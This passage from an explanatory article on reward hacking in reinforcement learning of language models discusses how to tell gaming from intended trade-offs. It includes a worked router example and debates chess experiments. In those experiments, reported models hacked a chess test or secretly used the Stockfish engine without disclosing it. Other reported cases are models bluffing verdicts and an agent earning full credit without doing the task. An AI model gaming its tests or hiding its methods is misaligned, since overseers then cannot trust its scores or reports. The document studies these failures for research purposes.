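The runs that survived from a starting ratio of 0.95 are consistent with the threshold, because their share of valid proofs rose from 77 percent to about 87 percent during training, which lifted the ratio above 1. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the grader with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's original success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but better proofs no longer increased it. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, five runs with the real grader ended with at least 60 percent honest verdicts, while all nine with the lottery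 collapsed.

They also varied the starting model. On harder deductions, at a ratio of 0.92, three runs from the original model ended with 20 to 47 percent honest verdicts. With the same rewards, three runs from a model that had first practised writing valid proofs ended with 78 to 82 percent. Honesty earned the practised model more reward than bluffing, so the original model's low honesty was partly a training failure. If a policy starts out behaving well but drifts back to the unwanted behaviour, the reward is a more likely cause.

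### Curves, coverage and samples

Rising reward with falling held-out accuracy is the usual warning sign of gaming. It can also be an intended trade-off, because a policy that saves money may give up some accuracy. To tell them apart, designers can recalculate the whole reward with an independent measure of quality in place of the grader's score. If the recalculated reward, *q* − *wc*, still rises, the policy has made the intended trade-off. If it falls, the policy is probably exploiting the grader.

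A flat reward curve is also ambiguous. Verma recommends checking how many groups contain only responses with the same reward. If most do and held-out accuracy is also flat, the algorithm has little to learn from. If rewards vary within groups, the curve may lag behind the model's progress, by roughly 50 to 100 steps in Verma's runs. When accuracy is near 50 percent, even a 500-question test set has a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, so small test sets can't reliably detect small changes in accuracy.

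An evaluation should report coverage alongside accuracy, because a policy can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest questions. If a task has two possible verdicts, the evaluation should report both error rates, because a policy can lower one by favoring one verdict. At a payoff ratio of 3, Bottman and Oblomkov's two code models caught 93 and 87 percent of buggy programs. But they accepted only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs, down from 80 and 74 percent before training.

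Reading samples can reveal faults that none of these numbers show. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a book chapter, stopped without writing the requested summary, and received full credit. The paper attributes this to the evaluator and reports no attempt to exploit it. Errors can also lower scores. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that an agent had scored zero on many τ-bench tasks because the grader never ran. Replaying its actions through the grader raised its accuracy from 30 to 43 percent.

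The most useful samples to read may be those whose reward rose most during training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* found that responses with a higher reward than the pre-RL model's were more likely than average to be hacks.

### A worked example

The following log is invented. A router uses the two models from the running example, with *w* = 0.02 for each cent. Half the questions are easy and half are hard. The cheap model is right on 95 percent of easy questions and 25 percent of hard ones, and the expensive model is right on 98 percent of easy questions and 82 percent of hard ones. Training uses ordinary GRPO with groups of eight. The two columns for right answers cover all questions, including those the router declined.

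| Step | Cheap (%) | Expensive (%) | Declined (%) | Right, by grader (%) | Right, by people (%) | Cost (cents) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 50 | 50 | 3.7 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 75 | 74 | 5.8 | 0.63 |
| 600 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 66 | 65 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 59 | 1.0 | 0.58 |

The router gave more right answers overall in the last row than in the first, because coverage rose from 67 to 100 percent. The reward rose too, even though accuracy on the answered questions fell from 75 to 60 percent, a pattern that resembles gaming. Human marks stay within a point of the grader's, so the router isn't exploiting grading errors.

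The trained router earns less than simple policies do, which is evidence of a training failure. Always using the expensive model earns 0.70, and even choosing between the two models at random earns 0.64. The best policy sends easy questions to the cheap model and hard ones to the expensive model, and earns 0.775. It remains the best for any *w* between about 0.003 and 0.063. If runs at *w* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.05 also ended with the router using only the cheap model, that would be further evidence.

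The groups suggest that the cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. On easy questions, most groups contain only right answers, so the division magnifies the gap between rewards of 0.98 for the cheap model and 0.80 for the expensive one. A router that can't yet tell easy questions from hard ones then learns to prefer the cheap model for all of them. Without the division, the expensive model's advantage of 0.39 on hard questions would outweigh its disadvantage of 0.15 on easy ones. The designers should therefore keep *w* and change the algorithm.

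Suppose *w* had been 0.08. Always using the cheap model would earn 0.52, more than any other policy, so the same final behaviour would no longer be a training failure. At this weight, a right answer is worth 12.5 cents, but each additional right answer from the expensive model costs about 16 cents on hard questions. If the designers are willing to pay that, they have misstated the reward and should lower *w*. Otherwise, the router has made the trade-off they intended.

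### When the instruction is ambiguous

Designers can't always say which outcome they meant, and a written task may not specify it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a grey area in which the instructions give an agent a goal but don't list every allowed or forbidden action. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a reward during training from exploiting a flawed task description during use, when the written task takes the place of the reward.

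Much of the dispute concerns chess. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) told models to beat a chess engine and found that o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the test by default. A later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), judged that the study measured the intended concept reasonably well, but was less sure how fully it covered that concept or how far its results generalise.

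In November 2026, Hoang repeated a newer chess experiment with GPT-6 Astra. The instructions said that the test would evaluate the model's ability to play chess and that only a win would score. They listed Python and a chess library as available but didn't mention an engine. The model used the Stockfish engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. It won 19 games and drew one. Hoang then changed "your ability" to "your own ability" and linked a definition requiring the decisions to come from the model's own thinking. In five games with the definition, the model never used the engine and lost all five.

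There is a good case for calling the first result gaming. Hoang accepts that a test of someone's chess ability normally implies that they choose their own moves. Stockfish's moves reveal nothing about the model's ability. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that an aligned system would, among other things, follow a reasonable interpretation of its instructions. Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, argues that finding the right wording afterwards helps little, because users need to know in advance that a system will do what they mean.

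Hoang counters that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. The instructions also asked for a win against the best chess algorithms and did not forbid an engine. The model stopped using an engine when the definition excluded engines, so Hoang sees less reason to say that it had knowingly broken a rule.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, namely whether the chess model gamed its test and whether it cheated. A system can game its score without understanding the intended aim, as the boat in CoastRunners did. The chess model gamed its test if the testers wanted to measure its own play. Cheating is a stronger charge because it implies that the model recognised the rule and broke it. The model did not disclose its methods, which is some evidence of cheating, but the published instructions did not ask it to.

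The sample is large enough to show that the wording mattered. If it had made no difference, all five games without the engine would have fallen in the group with the definition only about once in 53,000 times. But five games are too few to show that the definition reliably prevents engine use. Even if the model used the engine 45 percent of the time with the definition, about one set of five games in 20 would show no engine use. Hoang also tried 41 shorter wordings and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. In those games, the model never used the engine with three of the wordings, used it once with the fourth and used it three times with the fifth. These differences could easily be due to chance.

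All these games involved one model and one task, so they don't show how often ambiguity explains apparent gaming elsewhere. They also don't show how the model interpreted the original instructions. Asking it in separate runs whether those instructions allow using an engine would be a more direct test, though its answer might not match the interpretation it acts on during a game.
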